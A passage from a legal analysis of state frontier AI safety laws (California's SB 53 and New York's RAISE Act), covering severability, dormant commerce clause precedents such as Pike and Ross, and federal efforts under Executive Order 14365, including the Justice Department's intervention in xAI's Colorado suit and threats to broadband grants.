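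The state has a good answer because reporting laws commonly make a company decide whether an event meets a legal definition, such as whether an employee's injury is work-related. Neither act prevents the developer from writing that it is filing as a precaution and doubts that the incident was dangerous. If a court still objected, it could block the requirement to give reasons, but the developer would have to make the same judgment privately to know whether it had to file.

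A week later, a journalist asks about the incident. Neither act requires the company to reply, but it could face a penalty if a spokesperson falsely says that the monitoring system worked throughout. A penalty would be much harder to defend if the spokesperson said that the incident reveals nothing about the long-term danger of AI, because that is an opinion on a public question.

The company may also have to send both states a later summary if it assesses what the incident means for its internal use of the model. That summary would be easier to challenge than the incident report because it would contain more prediction, even though the same officials would read both.

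Finally, suppose New York's attorney general demands the original logs and all messages between the safety team and outside campaign groups. The logs are plainly relevant to the incident. The messages could reveal whom employees associate with, which makes the demand for them more like the one First Choice challenged. The company could hand over the logs and challenge the demand for the messages in federal court.

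### Which duties could stand alone

Because both acts have severability clauses, a successful challenge to one duty needn't invalidate the others. New York's clause, unlike California's, doesn't mention invalid applications, so a New York court would have less guidance from the text if a duty were invalid only for certain developers.

The basic items in the transparency report can operate alone because they don't depend on the framework or on any view of risk. The incident reports, the ban on false statements about risk and, in California, the whistleblower protections can also operate alone. The internal-use summaries are also separate in form because they cover any assessment, not only those made under the framework.

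Other duties depend on the framework. A large developer must summarize assessments "conducted pursuant to" it and must not mislead anyone about complying with it. If a court struck down the entire framework requirement, those duties would have nothing to refer to, and the penalty for violating a framework would also disappear.

A court could preserve more of the law by removing only the duty to publish. Large developers would still have to write a framework and follow it, and officials could ask to see it during an investigation. The wording of SB 53 would allow this, because "publish" is one of four separate verbs. It is less clear whether the legislature would have wanted the rest of the law without publication, given its stated intent "to create more transparency". It probably would have, since it also wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care, and an unpublished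 framework still serves that purpose.

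## The dormant commerce clause and state rules for out-of-state AI developers

The dormant commerce clause concerns where a law's effects fall rather than what the law makes a developer say, so a developer could invoke it even against duties that compel no speech, such as the duty to follow its own safety framework. Developers usually train one model for the whole country, so a New York or California rule can change what engineers do in Texas. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that this kind of out-of-state effect is not enough on its own to invalidate a state law.

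### Three ways a state law can fail

A challenger can make any of three arguments:

- The law discriminates against out-of-state businesses in favour of local ones. Courts strike down nearly all such laws. A state can save one only by proving that no even-handed rule would serve the same legitimate purpose, as Maine did in 1986 when it defended a ban on imported baitfish that could carry parasites.
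- The law controls commerce that takes place wholly in other states, which lawyers call extraterritoriality.
- The law treats everyone alike, but its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. This is Pike balancing.

Companies usually bring these claims, though a Justice Department task force on state AI laws may also do so.

Pike balancing comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). A company grew high-quality cantaloupes in Parker, Arizona, but had no packing sheds there. It packed them at its plant in nearby California and shipped them in containers bearing the California packer's name. An Arizona official ordered the company not to send cantaloupes out of the state unless it had packed them in approved containers. To obey, it would have had to build a packing plant in or near Parker for about $200,000.

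The Supreme Court ruled for the company. Arizona wanted buyers to know where the melons came from, to improve its growers' reputation. The Court thought this interest too minimal to justify making the company build a plant it did not need. Under the test it announced, an even-handed law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Courts also consider whether the state could achieve its aim with less effect on other states.

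### National Pork Producers v. Ross

California's Proposition 12 bans the sale in the state of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, or from those pigs' immediate offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Two farm groups sued but conceded that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike. They lost in the lower courts, and the Supreme Court ruled against them five to four in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

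The farm groups first argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere. They relied on three older decisions against state laws on milk, liquor and beer prices. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, explained that each of those laws had protected local businesses or deprived outsiders of a competitive advantage. He added that virtually all state laws have ripple effects beyond state borders. The Court was unanimous on this point, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Limits Challenges to State Laws and Regulatory Authority*.

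The justices divided over the groups' second argument, that the law failed Pike balancing.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does a large effect on commerce elsewhere make a law almost automatically invalid? | None | All nine |
| Can a court weigh this law's economic costs against its moral and health benefits? | Six: Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Three: Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
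| Did the farm groups adequately allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Five: Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett, Jackson | Four: Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Should the Pike claim survive? | Four: Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Five: Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett |

The farm groups lost on Pike balancing because only four justices agreed with them both that a court could compare the law's costs with its benefits and that the groups had alleged a large enough burden to require the comparison. Each point had a majority on its own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the costs were substantial but that no court could compare them with the benefits. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought a court could make the comparison but that the groups had not alleged a large enough burden.

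Pike balancing therefore still applies to laws that don't discriminate, as SCOTUSblog noted after the decision. A challenger must first show that the law substantially burdens interstate commerce, then that the burden clearly exceeds the local benefits. Four justices said that harm to some companies' preferred "methods of operation" is not a substantial burden. The majority urged courts to use "extreme caution" before striking down an even-handed law on this ground. Even the International Center for Law & Economics' *State Laws with Out-of-State Economic Impacts* (2025), which criticizes conflicting state rules, calls *Ross* a sign of the judiciary's "significant retreat" from policing such laws.

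### How lower courts have applied Ross

Both appeals courts that would hear challenges to SB 53 and the RAISE Act have rejected commerce clause claims since *Ross*. In *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld California's refusal to license cardroom owners who hold more than 1% of a business that offers casino-style gambling, even in states where casinos are legal. The decision supports the view that a state may attach conditions to business within its borders even if they influence decisions made elsewhere.

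In *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James*, decided in July 2025, the Second Circuit considered a New York law that requires gun companies to use reasonable controls to prevent the unlawful sale and use of their products in the state. The industry brought a facial challenge but failed to show that the law discriminated, imposed an undue burden or regulated wholly out-of-state conduct in every application, according to *Second Circuit Upholds New York's Landmark Gun Industry Accountability Law* by Everytown Law, an advocacy group that supports the law. On June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way*.

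In the gun ruling, the Second Circuit still described the commerce clause as barring a state from applying its law to commerce "wholly outside" its borders. A developer with little connection to New York could rely on that statement in a narrower, as-applied challenge.

One appeals court has struck down a law on this ground since *Ross*. Minnesota had limited the prices manufacturers could charge wholesalers for certain drugs, even in sales outside Minnesota, if the drug eventually reached a consumer in the state. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), the Eighth Circuit held that Minnesota was controlling prices in out-of-state transactions. The law firm Arnold & Porter discussed the ruling in *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for the American Innovators Network, a technology industry group.

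The Minnesota case differs from *Ross* because California set a condition on pork sold in California, while Minnesota regulated a term of sales between companies outside Minnesota. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not fix the price or terms of any sale. They more closely resemble California's climate disclosure laws, which also apply to out-of-state companies. The trial judge dismissed the business groups' commerce clause claim against those laws in February 2025.

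### Andreessen Horowitz's argument against the RAISE Act

In September 2025, Perault and Ramaswamy argued that several state AI proposals, including the RAISE Act, were vulnerable under Pike balancing. They contended that the version of the RAISE Act New York's legislature passed that year would have low local benefits and high out-of-state costs that developers could not avoid. The state has since replaced that version.

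On costs, they pointed out that the act applied to any model deployed even partly in New York. A developer that trained its model elsewhere and had no contract with anyone in New York could become liable when another company used the model there. A company in Seattle or Austin would have to publish information about safety practices designed and implemented outside New York. Small companies would suffer most, since they often have no legal department. As evidence, the firm cites a study of Europe's privacy law, after which small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%.

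They also counted nonfinancial burdens. A developer might neglect routine safety problems while documenting catastrophic ones, or hold back a useful product because the law made it list the product's risks but not its benefits.

On the act's benefits, Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that none of its provisions strengthened protection against unsafe or harmful use. A malicious developer could follow all the required procedures and still release a dangerous product.

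Their point about avoiding the costs is the most specific to AI. Pork producers could convert all their farms, separate the pigs meant for California, or stop selling there. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't keep it out of New York, and users can easily ignore a licence that forbids use there. A developer also can't write a safety framework that covers its model's risks in only one state. Many users pay nothing, so there may be no price to raise. The firm concedes that a judge might regard free access as a preferred way of doing business, which *Ross* does not protect, but replies that one state's law could then end free access nationwide.

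The 2026 amendment weakened this argument considerably. The act now applies only to companies that train frontier models, and its most costly duties apply only to the large ones, so it will cover few startups. The firm had also feared that New York could block a model's release because of an "unreasonable risk", but the amended act follows California's approach and has no such standard.

The argument had weaknesses even in 2025. The firm's claim that the act contained no protective provision is hard to reconcile with the duty to "implement appropriate safeguards" that the firm itself quotes. The four *Ross* dissenters would have sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the Pike claim could proceed, not invalidated California's pork law, as the firm says. The firm also relies on the same dissent for its point about non-financial harms, but three justices in the majority rejected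 the idea that such harms count on their own.

In *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), the firm later identified a practical problem with its strategy. The paper concedes that states rarely write AI laws that treat outsiders worse, and that judges almost never have the data to compare costs with benefits. It proposes that legislatures publish cost estimates with each bill and that federal agencies study the effects of state laws. For now, the lack of evidence hurts challengers more than states, because challengers have to prove that the burden is clearly excessive.

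xAI raised both extraterritoriality and Pike balancing in April 2026, when it sued over Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. It objected that the law applied to any system affecting even one Colorado resident, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. A magistrate judge suspended enforcement that month without ruling on the claims, after a joint request from xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported the order). xAI said that complying might mean redesigning or retraining Grok. That would be a heavier burden than writing the documents that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require.

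### Support from legal scholars

Legal scholar Kevin Frazier makes a related argument that relies less on Pike balancing. In *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), he wrote that some state AI laws may violate a constitutional ban on extraterritorial legislation. He derives the ban from several provisions, including the Import-Export Clause, which restricts state taxes on imports and exports. *Ross* leaves some room for this argument because Gorsuch acknowledged that courts must sometimes decide where one state's authority ends and another's begins, but he did not say that requiring a company to report on its product would cross that line.

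Frazier (2026) goes further in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute. He argues that more than a century of Supreme Court decisions reflect a principle, so far unnamed, against state laws that obstruct national interests. A trial judge would have little reason to apply an unnamed principle instead of the test in *Ross*.

A Texas Law Review essay, *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in. Under that approach, a state would have a stronger case against a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers, and can usually locate its users and block some of them, than against a developer that offers its model for download and may never learn where people run it.

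### Bullock's reply

In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (December 2025), Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI calls the firm's commerce clause theory "legally dubious and unlikely to succeed in court", at least against the frontier safety laws. He argues mainly that these laws generally do not favour local companies and that judges should not replace a legislature's view of the laws' safety benefits with their own.

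The argument that these laws do not discriminate against out-of-state developers is well founded. SB 53 applies equally to California's own developers, which include several of the largest in the world. New York has fewer developers, so the RAISE Act falls mostly on out-of-state companies, but that does not make it discriminatory. In *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil refiners owning petrol stations even though Maryland had no refiners of its own.

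One possible exception is the RAISE Act's exemption for academic research at New York universities. Since the dormant commerce clause protects non-profits too, a university in another state could object that it has to comply when a New York university does not. But the exemption will rarely matter, and a court could correct it without striking down the rest of the act.

On safety benefits, Bullock quotes Gorsuch's statement that such policy choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". He also notes that the Court in *Pike* distinguished Arizona's order from safety laws, a field in which it had long accepted local regulation. In his view, the firm's claim that the RAISE Act would do little for safety is a policy judgment that New York's legislature disagreed with.

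This overstates the protection that *Ross* gives legislatures. The passage Bullock quotes comes from a part of Gorsuch's opinion that only three justices joined, while six thought courts could weigh economic costs against other benefits. The Supreme Court has also struck down state safety rules for trains and trucks after examining evidence that they did little for safety. New York's better defence is that its act imposes no substantial burden on interstate commerce. If so, a court need not weigh the benefits.

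*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay, adds the reply that technology has changed since *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997). In that case, a federal judge struck down New York's restrictions on online adult material because publishers could not tell where their readers were. Companies can now identify users' locations and already adapt their products to local privacy laws, so the essay predicts that courts will demand concrete evidence that complying with different state laws is infeasible. This argument applies better to rules about a product's features than to a duty to publish one document about a model that everyone uses.

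### Can a developer obey both states?

State AI laws can differ without being incompatible, although opponents often describe them as a patchwork of inconsistent rules. Two older Supreme Court cases illustrate a serious conflict between state rules.

In *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), Arizona limited the length of trains, so railways had to break up longer trains at the border or run short ones through neighbouring states as well. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks while Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck had to change its mudguards to cross both states legally. The Supreme Court struck down both rules. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eliminating State Law "Obstruction" of National Artificial Intelligence Policy* calls the internet a natural fit for this line of cases, and notes that the four *Ross* dissenters would not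 confine these cases to transport.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act differ in several ways, but a developer can comply with both.

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act | How to meet both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an incident that poses no imminent danger | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Report to both within 72 hours |
| Describing practices in the safety framework | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | Publish one framework with the detail New York requires |
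| Sending summaries of internal-use risks | To California's emergency office | To an office in New York's financial regulator | Send the same summary to both |
| Disclosing owners | Not required | Required for large developers | File in New York only |
| Protecting employees who report dangers | Required | Not in the act | Protect all employees |

None of these pairs conflicts the way the mudguard rules did. Where both acts cover the same subject, following the stricter one satisfies both, and where only one state imposes a duty, the other does not forbid compliance. The train case is a better comparison for challengers, since a developer may follow New York's stricter rules everywhere. But filing a report 12 days early is a far smaller burden than rearranging trains at a border.

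A challenger could still argue under the second part of the *Pike* test that New York could achieve its aims with less burden on developers by accepting the reports they already send to California. Neither act provides for this. The argument would be stronger if many more states required separate filings, especially if their definitions of an incident diverged. New York's regulator could also create a conflict by requiring developers to publish something that another state requires them to keep confidential. The act allows redactions to comply with other laws, which would resolve some such conflicts.

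### A worked example: a developer in Texas

Suppose a company with its headquarters, engineers and data centres in Texas earns $2 billion a year. It trains a frontier model there and sells subscriptions across the country, including California and New York. Complying with the two acts costs it $5 million a year, a figure chosen for illustration.

A discrimination claim would fail because a rival in San Francisco or Manhattan with the same revenue owes the same duties. A claim that the states control conduct in Texas would probably fail too. The acts affect how the company documents its work in Texas, but the duties concern a model it offers to people in California and New York. California was likewise allowed to consider how out-of-state farmers raised the pigs whose meat Californians bought.

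Under Pike balancing, the company would first have to prove a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Its compliance costs are 0.25% of its revenue. In *Ross*, the farm groups alleged a 9.2% increase in costs, and four of the nine justices still thought the burden insufficient. The company could raise its prices slightly or stop serving the two states, though leaving would be expensive because about a sixth of Americans live there. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought California's 13% share of the pork market made it infeasible for many farmers to leave, but no other justice joined his separate opinion. If a court went on to weigh the benefits, $5 million a year would be a small cost compared with even a slight reduction in the risk of mass deaths.

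The company has a better argument about a second model it uses only in its Texas offices. The RAISE Act does not apply, because nobody develops, deploys or operates that model in New York. SB 53 has no equivalent territorial limit, and its duty to summarize risks from internal use could be read to cover the model. If so, the company could argue that California is regulating conduct wholly outside its borders. California would reply that a dangerous model in Texas could harm Californians and that the company does business in the state. A court might avoid the constitutional question, since California courts presume that a statute does not apply to conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature clearly says so.

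The case also changes if the company offers its model for download, forbids its use in New York and has no customers there, but a Brooklyn startup deploys the model anyway. That deployment could bring the Texas company under the RAISE Act. This resembles the Minnesota drug case, because New York's rule would reach up the supply chain to a company that sold nothing in the state. It also raises the *Ross* dissenters' concern, discussed in the American Bar Association's *Supreme Court Ends Looming Legal Threat*, about a law that requires compliance from producers who don't wish to sell in the regulated market. New York could answer that it requires only information and doesn't regulate the terms of release. The company would still have a much stronger as-applied claim than a developer that sells subscriptions to New Yorkers.

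### A state AI law that would fail

If New York required the same safety documents but exempted developers headquartered in the state, the Texas company would have to pay for compliance while a Manhattan competitor selling a similar model to the same customers would not. Bullock gives this type of law as an example of one that would probably be unconstitutional. New York would have to prove that an even-handed rule could not protect its residents, and it could hardly do so, because a model's danger doesn't depend on where its developer is based.

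A law can also be struck down even if it treats in-state and out-of-state developers the same. If New York required every developer to have its models tested in a New York laboratory, the Texas company might have to build or rent one and repeat tests it had already run in Austin. The rule would move testing into New York, much as Arizona's order would have moved packing into Arizona, without making the tests more accurate. A court could strike it down under *Pike* with little need to estimate the risk of catastrophe, because New York could get the same safety information from tests in Texas.

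## What the President and federal agencies can do against state AI laws

The federal government has been trying to stop state AI laws since December 11, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Until Congress passes one, the order directs federal officials to act against the most onerous state laws through lawsuits, conditions on grants, and action by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

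### What Executive Order 14365 directs officials to do

The order objects that 50 different state regimes make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups, that some states require developers to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws regulate beyond state borders. It singles out only Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination".

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline | Possible effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
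|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | A court could block duties it finds unlawful |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | None directly; the list supplies targets for sections 3 and 5 |
| 5(a) | Commerce Department | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Financial pressure on the states |
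| 5(b) | All agencies | Consider similar conditions on discretionary grants | None | Financial pressure on the states |
| 6 | FCC chairman | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the list is published | Preemption, if the FCC has the authority |
| 7 | FTC chairman | Explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws on AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | Little, since neither act tells a model what to say |
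| 8 | Two presidential advisers | Draft a preemption bill for Congress | None | None unless Congress passes it |

Section 4 requires Commerce's list to identify at least the laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and those that may compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the Constitution. Whether SB 53, the RAISE Act or AB 2013 fits the second description depends on First Amendment questions that courts have not settled. The Commerce Department's opinion would not bind a judge.

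According to Bullock, a draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 criticized SB 53 by name alongside the Colorado law and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks. The final order omits both remarks. Bullock thought this made it less likely that the administration would target SB 53, moving the odds from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". But the final wording doesn't legally protect SB 53, because section 4 covers compelled disclosures in general.

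### Why the order displaces no state law

An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal laws and treaties override state law, and a President can't add to that list alone. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to give effect to an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the President power to make such a rule.

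As Bullock points out, Order 14365 does not purport to preempt any state law, and its text anticipates a national standard that Congress has yet to create. Section 9 requires officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so an agency that lacked power over state AI laws before December 2025 still lacks it. A developer that refuses to publish its safety framework in California can't cite the order as a defence.

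The order can still affect states indirectly. It tells federal lawyers which states to sue and grant officials which to pressure, and a state may decide a law isn't worth a lawsuit or a dispute over grants.

### The Justice Department's intervention in Colorado

The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo from the Attorney General dated January 9, created the group that section 3 of the order required. The group's "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the President's policy. The memo repeats the order's grounds for suing, which are that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful".

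The Justice Department first joined a case against a state AI law on April 24, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI had sued Colorado two weeks earlier over SB 24-205, which required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as hiring, mortgage approval and university admissions. The law also made developers disclose to the public and the state's Attorney General how they evaluated and reduced the risk of such discrimination.

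xAI's complaint raised claims under the First Amendment, the commerce clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race, sex and similar characteristics. The department took up only the last of these. It made two arguments, which Barnes & Thornburg summarize:

- Colorado compelled discrimination. By holding companies responsible for unequal results on the basis of statistics alone, it would push them to adjust their systems by race or sex. Where places are limited, as in hiring, helping one group would mean discriminating against another.
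- Colorado authorized discrimination. It exempted systems used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and so allowed different treatment without the justification that the Constitution demands.

The intervention therefore left out both of the specific grounds in the task force's memo, and it did not support xAI's objection to the compelled disclosures. This is partly because of procedure. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance, but it gives no such right for speech or commerce claims. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico relied on that provision when he admitted the department on the day it applied, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. An equal protection claim also suited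 the administration's politics, since the Justice Department (2026) attacked "woke DEI ideology" when it announced the intervention and did not mention the task force.

### What happened to the Colorado case

Colorado's Attorney General, Philip Weiser, agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to put the case on hold, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on April 27. The order bars Weiser from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after the ruling. It also covers any replacement law that Colorado passed in the same legislative session. The order's wording isn't limited to xAI, although Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the law against that company.

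Colorado's legislature then replaced the law with SB 26-189. According to LawFuel, the bill passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. LawFuel calls the new law materially narrower. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the Attorney General scheduled a hearing on its implementing rules for October 26, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

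xAI must ask for its injunction within 28 days of the state's adoption of final rules, and it can amend its complaint to fit the new law. The docket showed no such request by mid-November. The case remains open, the law it attacked no longer exists, and Colorado can't yet enforce the new one. No judge has ruled on any of the constitutional claims.

It is hard to say how much the federal intervention contributed to the repeal. Polis had criticized the original law even though he signed it, and Bullock writes that he was willing to support broad federal preemption to get rid of it. A state that wants to keep its law can make a federal lawsuit much harder to win, as California has done by defending AB 2013 through an appeal.

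### Could the department sue over SB 53 or the RAISE Act?

The equal protection theory doesn't work against the frontier laws because they don't require developers to consider anyone's race or sex. The department would need another argument, and each of the obvious ones has a problem.

A preemption claim requires an existing federal rule that conflicts with the state law. Bullock expected the task force to find "slim pickings" until agencies write new rules, because companies could already have sued over any costly state law that plausibly conflicted with an existing rule. A commerce clause claim by the department would be as weak as one by a developer, since both acts treat local and out-of-state companies alike.

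The First Amendment offers better arguments, but the right not to speak belongs to the developers. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), the Third Circuit held that the federal government could not sue a city over police violations of residents' constitutional rights unless Congress had authorized the suit. That decision doesn't bind courts in California or New York, but either state would cite it. The department could avoid the problem by filing a brief in support of a developer's own lawsuit or asking the court's permission to join it. This would add political weight and good lawyers, but the judge would apply the same legal test.

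The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force in November 2026, using the President's preferred name for AI. The new task force leads the department's prosecutions of AI crimes as well as its AI lawsuits. It will absorb the earlier, single-purpose task force under an internal memo of October 13, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026). The department did not say how many staff the new task force would have. The merger could give lawsuits against states more resources, or it could divert attention from them to fraud cases.

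The federal government does not appear to have gone to court against another state AI law since the Colorado case. In July 2026, xAI sued on its own over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which creates realistic intimate images of people from ordinary ones. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal judge refused to suspend the ban on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the state enacted it, and did not discuss whether the company was likely to win. xAI has appealed.

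The Minnesota law restricts a product and has little to do with disclosure, but the ruling suggests that a developer may have trouble blocking the RAISE Act at the last minute. New York finished amending the act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, so a judge could ask why the developer had waited. The developer could reply that courts ordinarily treat a loss of free speech as irreparable harm, but xAI also made a First Amendment claim in Minnesota and lost.

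### The list of "onerous" laws

The order's other parts were supposed to rely on Commerce's list. Before the March 2026 deadline, S&P Global Market Intelligence described the list as a road map for the task force. The list also determines which states could lose broadband money.

It is uncertain whether the Commerce Department ever published the list. The Justice Department did not mention one when it announced its Colorado intervention six weeks after the deadline, and neither did the FTC in its later announcement about state AI laws. Those omissions are weak evidence that the list was never published, since neither agency needed it to act. The order let the task force sue over laws that were not on the list.

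A published list would still not invalidate any law. Commerce would only be stating its view that a state law conflicts with the President's policy, and states may pass such laws as long as they don't conflict with federal law. The practical consequence of listing a law would be financial.

### The threat to broadband money

Congress created the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) program in 2021 and gave it $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) divided the money among 56 states and territories. In June 2025 it withdrew its approval for "non-deployment" spending, meaning anything other than building networks. Bullock cites an estimate that non-deployment funds will total more than $21 billion. Section 5(a) of the order would make states with listed AI laws ineligible for these funds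 "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

The Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, and the Supreme Court has limited how the federal government may use grants to influence states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5% of a state's federal highway money if the state allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. It said that a condition must be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting, must relate to the purpose of the spending, and must not put so much pressure on states that it amounts to compulsion. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found compulsion because states that declined to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, risked losing all their existing Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget.

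The best objection to the BEAD condition is that Congress never approved it. Congress set a formula for distributing the money, and nothing in the statute appears to let NTIA withhold a share to change state policy on AI. States could also argue that the condition came too late, because NTIA had already told them in June 2023 how much they would receive, and that it has nothing to do with broadband. On the last point, the order asserts that fragmented AI regulation threatens BEAD networks and the growth of AI applications that rely on them. Bullock finds that hard to take seriously, and a duty to publish a safety framework seems unlikely to prevent anyone from building a broadband network.

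Bullock also considers the condition arguably coercive. That argument is harder to make for California and New York, because a one-time broadband grant is far smaller than Medicaid funding relative to their budgets. Their stronger argument would be that Congress did not authorize the condition.

States have already won a similar case. In 2025, the Department of Transportation tried to make its grants conditional on cooperation with immigration enforcement. A federal trial judge in Rhode Island ruled in November that the conditions exceeded the department's authority, were arbitrary and violated the Spending Clause. The BEAD statute gives the government two defences that it lacked in that case. The statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which courts set aside arbitrary agency action. It also requires courts hearing claims under the statute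 to uphold NTIA's decisions unless corruption, fraud or misconduct produced them. States would have to argue that these limits don't cover a claim that the agency had no authority at all. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but only narrowly.

Even an unlawful condition could work for a while, since a state might wait years for its money. The threat is greatest for states that need the money most. Bullock quotes two commentators who observed that smaller conservative states with large rural populations depend on BEAD, while "wealthy progressive states like California and New York" can afford to forgo it. The states with the most demanding AI disclosure laws are therefore among the least likely to give them up to get the money. The condition is more likely to discourage other states from passing similar laws.

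Section 5(b) reaches much further, directing every agency to determine whether it can attach similar conditions to its discretionary grants. Such grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion the federal government gives state and local governments each year. A state that already has a disfavoured law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce that law while it receives the money.

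Such an agreement could suspend most of SB 53 without repealing it, because only California's Attorney General can seek the act's main penalties. Whether each condition is legal would depend on the statute that authorizes the grant. An agency that funds AI research would have a more plausible reason to consider a state's AI laws than one that funds bridge construction.

### A federal disclosure standard from the FCC

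Section 6 of the order contemplates a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws. It gives the task to the FCC, which regulates telephone, broadcasting and related services. This section could weaken SB 53 and the RAISE Act more than any other part of the order if the FCC had the necessary power.

The order requires the FCC's chairman only to open a proceeding on whether to adopt such a standard. The 90-day period for doing so starts when Commerce publishes its list, so without a list the FCC isn't late. It is unclear whether the agency has opened a proceeding anyway. Even if it has, the FCC would have to complete the proceeding and issue a valid rule before it could displace any state law.

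That rule would need authorization from Congress. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot preempt state law unless Congress has given it the power to do so. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Bullock notes that the agency has never before claimed significant authority over AI development.

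The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said in 2025 that the agency was "taking a look" at whether the act gave it that authority. One possible source is section 253, which lets the FCC override state requirements that prevent a company from providing telecommunications service. The FCC would have to show that a state AI law has that effect. A law limiting the use of AI to manage a telephone network might conceivably do so, but a law that makes Anthropic or OpenAI publish a document about its model does not prevent anyone from offering telephone service.

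The FCC's last attempt at broad preemption also failed in court. In 2018 the agency repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, and forbade states to adopt their own. The D.C. Circuit struck down the ban on state rules in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), because the FCC had given up the authority over broadband that might have supported it. The Ninth Circuit later refused to block California's net neutrality law. If the FCC could not displace state rules for companies that carry internet traffic, it will have more difficulty doing so for companies that only use the internet to deliver a product.

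Recent Supreme Court decisions make a creative reading of the Communications Act of 1934 even harder to defend. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, and they expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. According to Bullock, even Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption of state AI laws, concluded that using the act for this purpose would be "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

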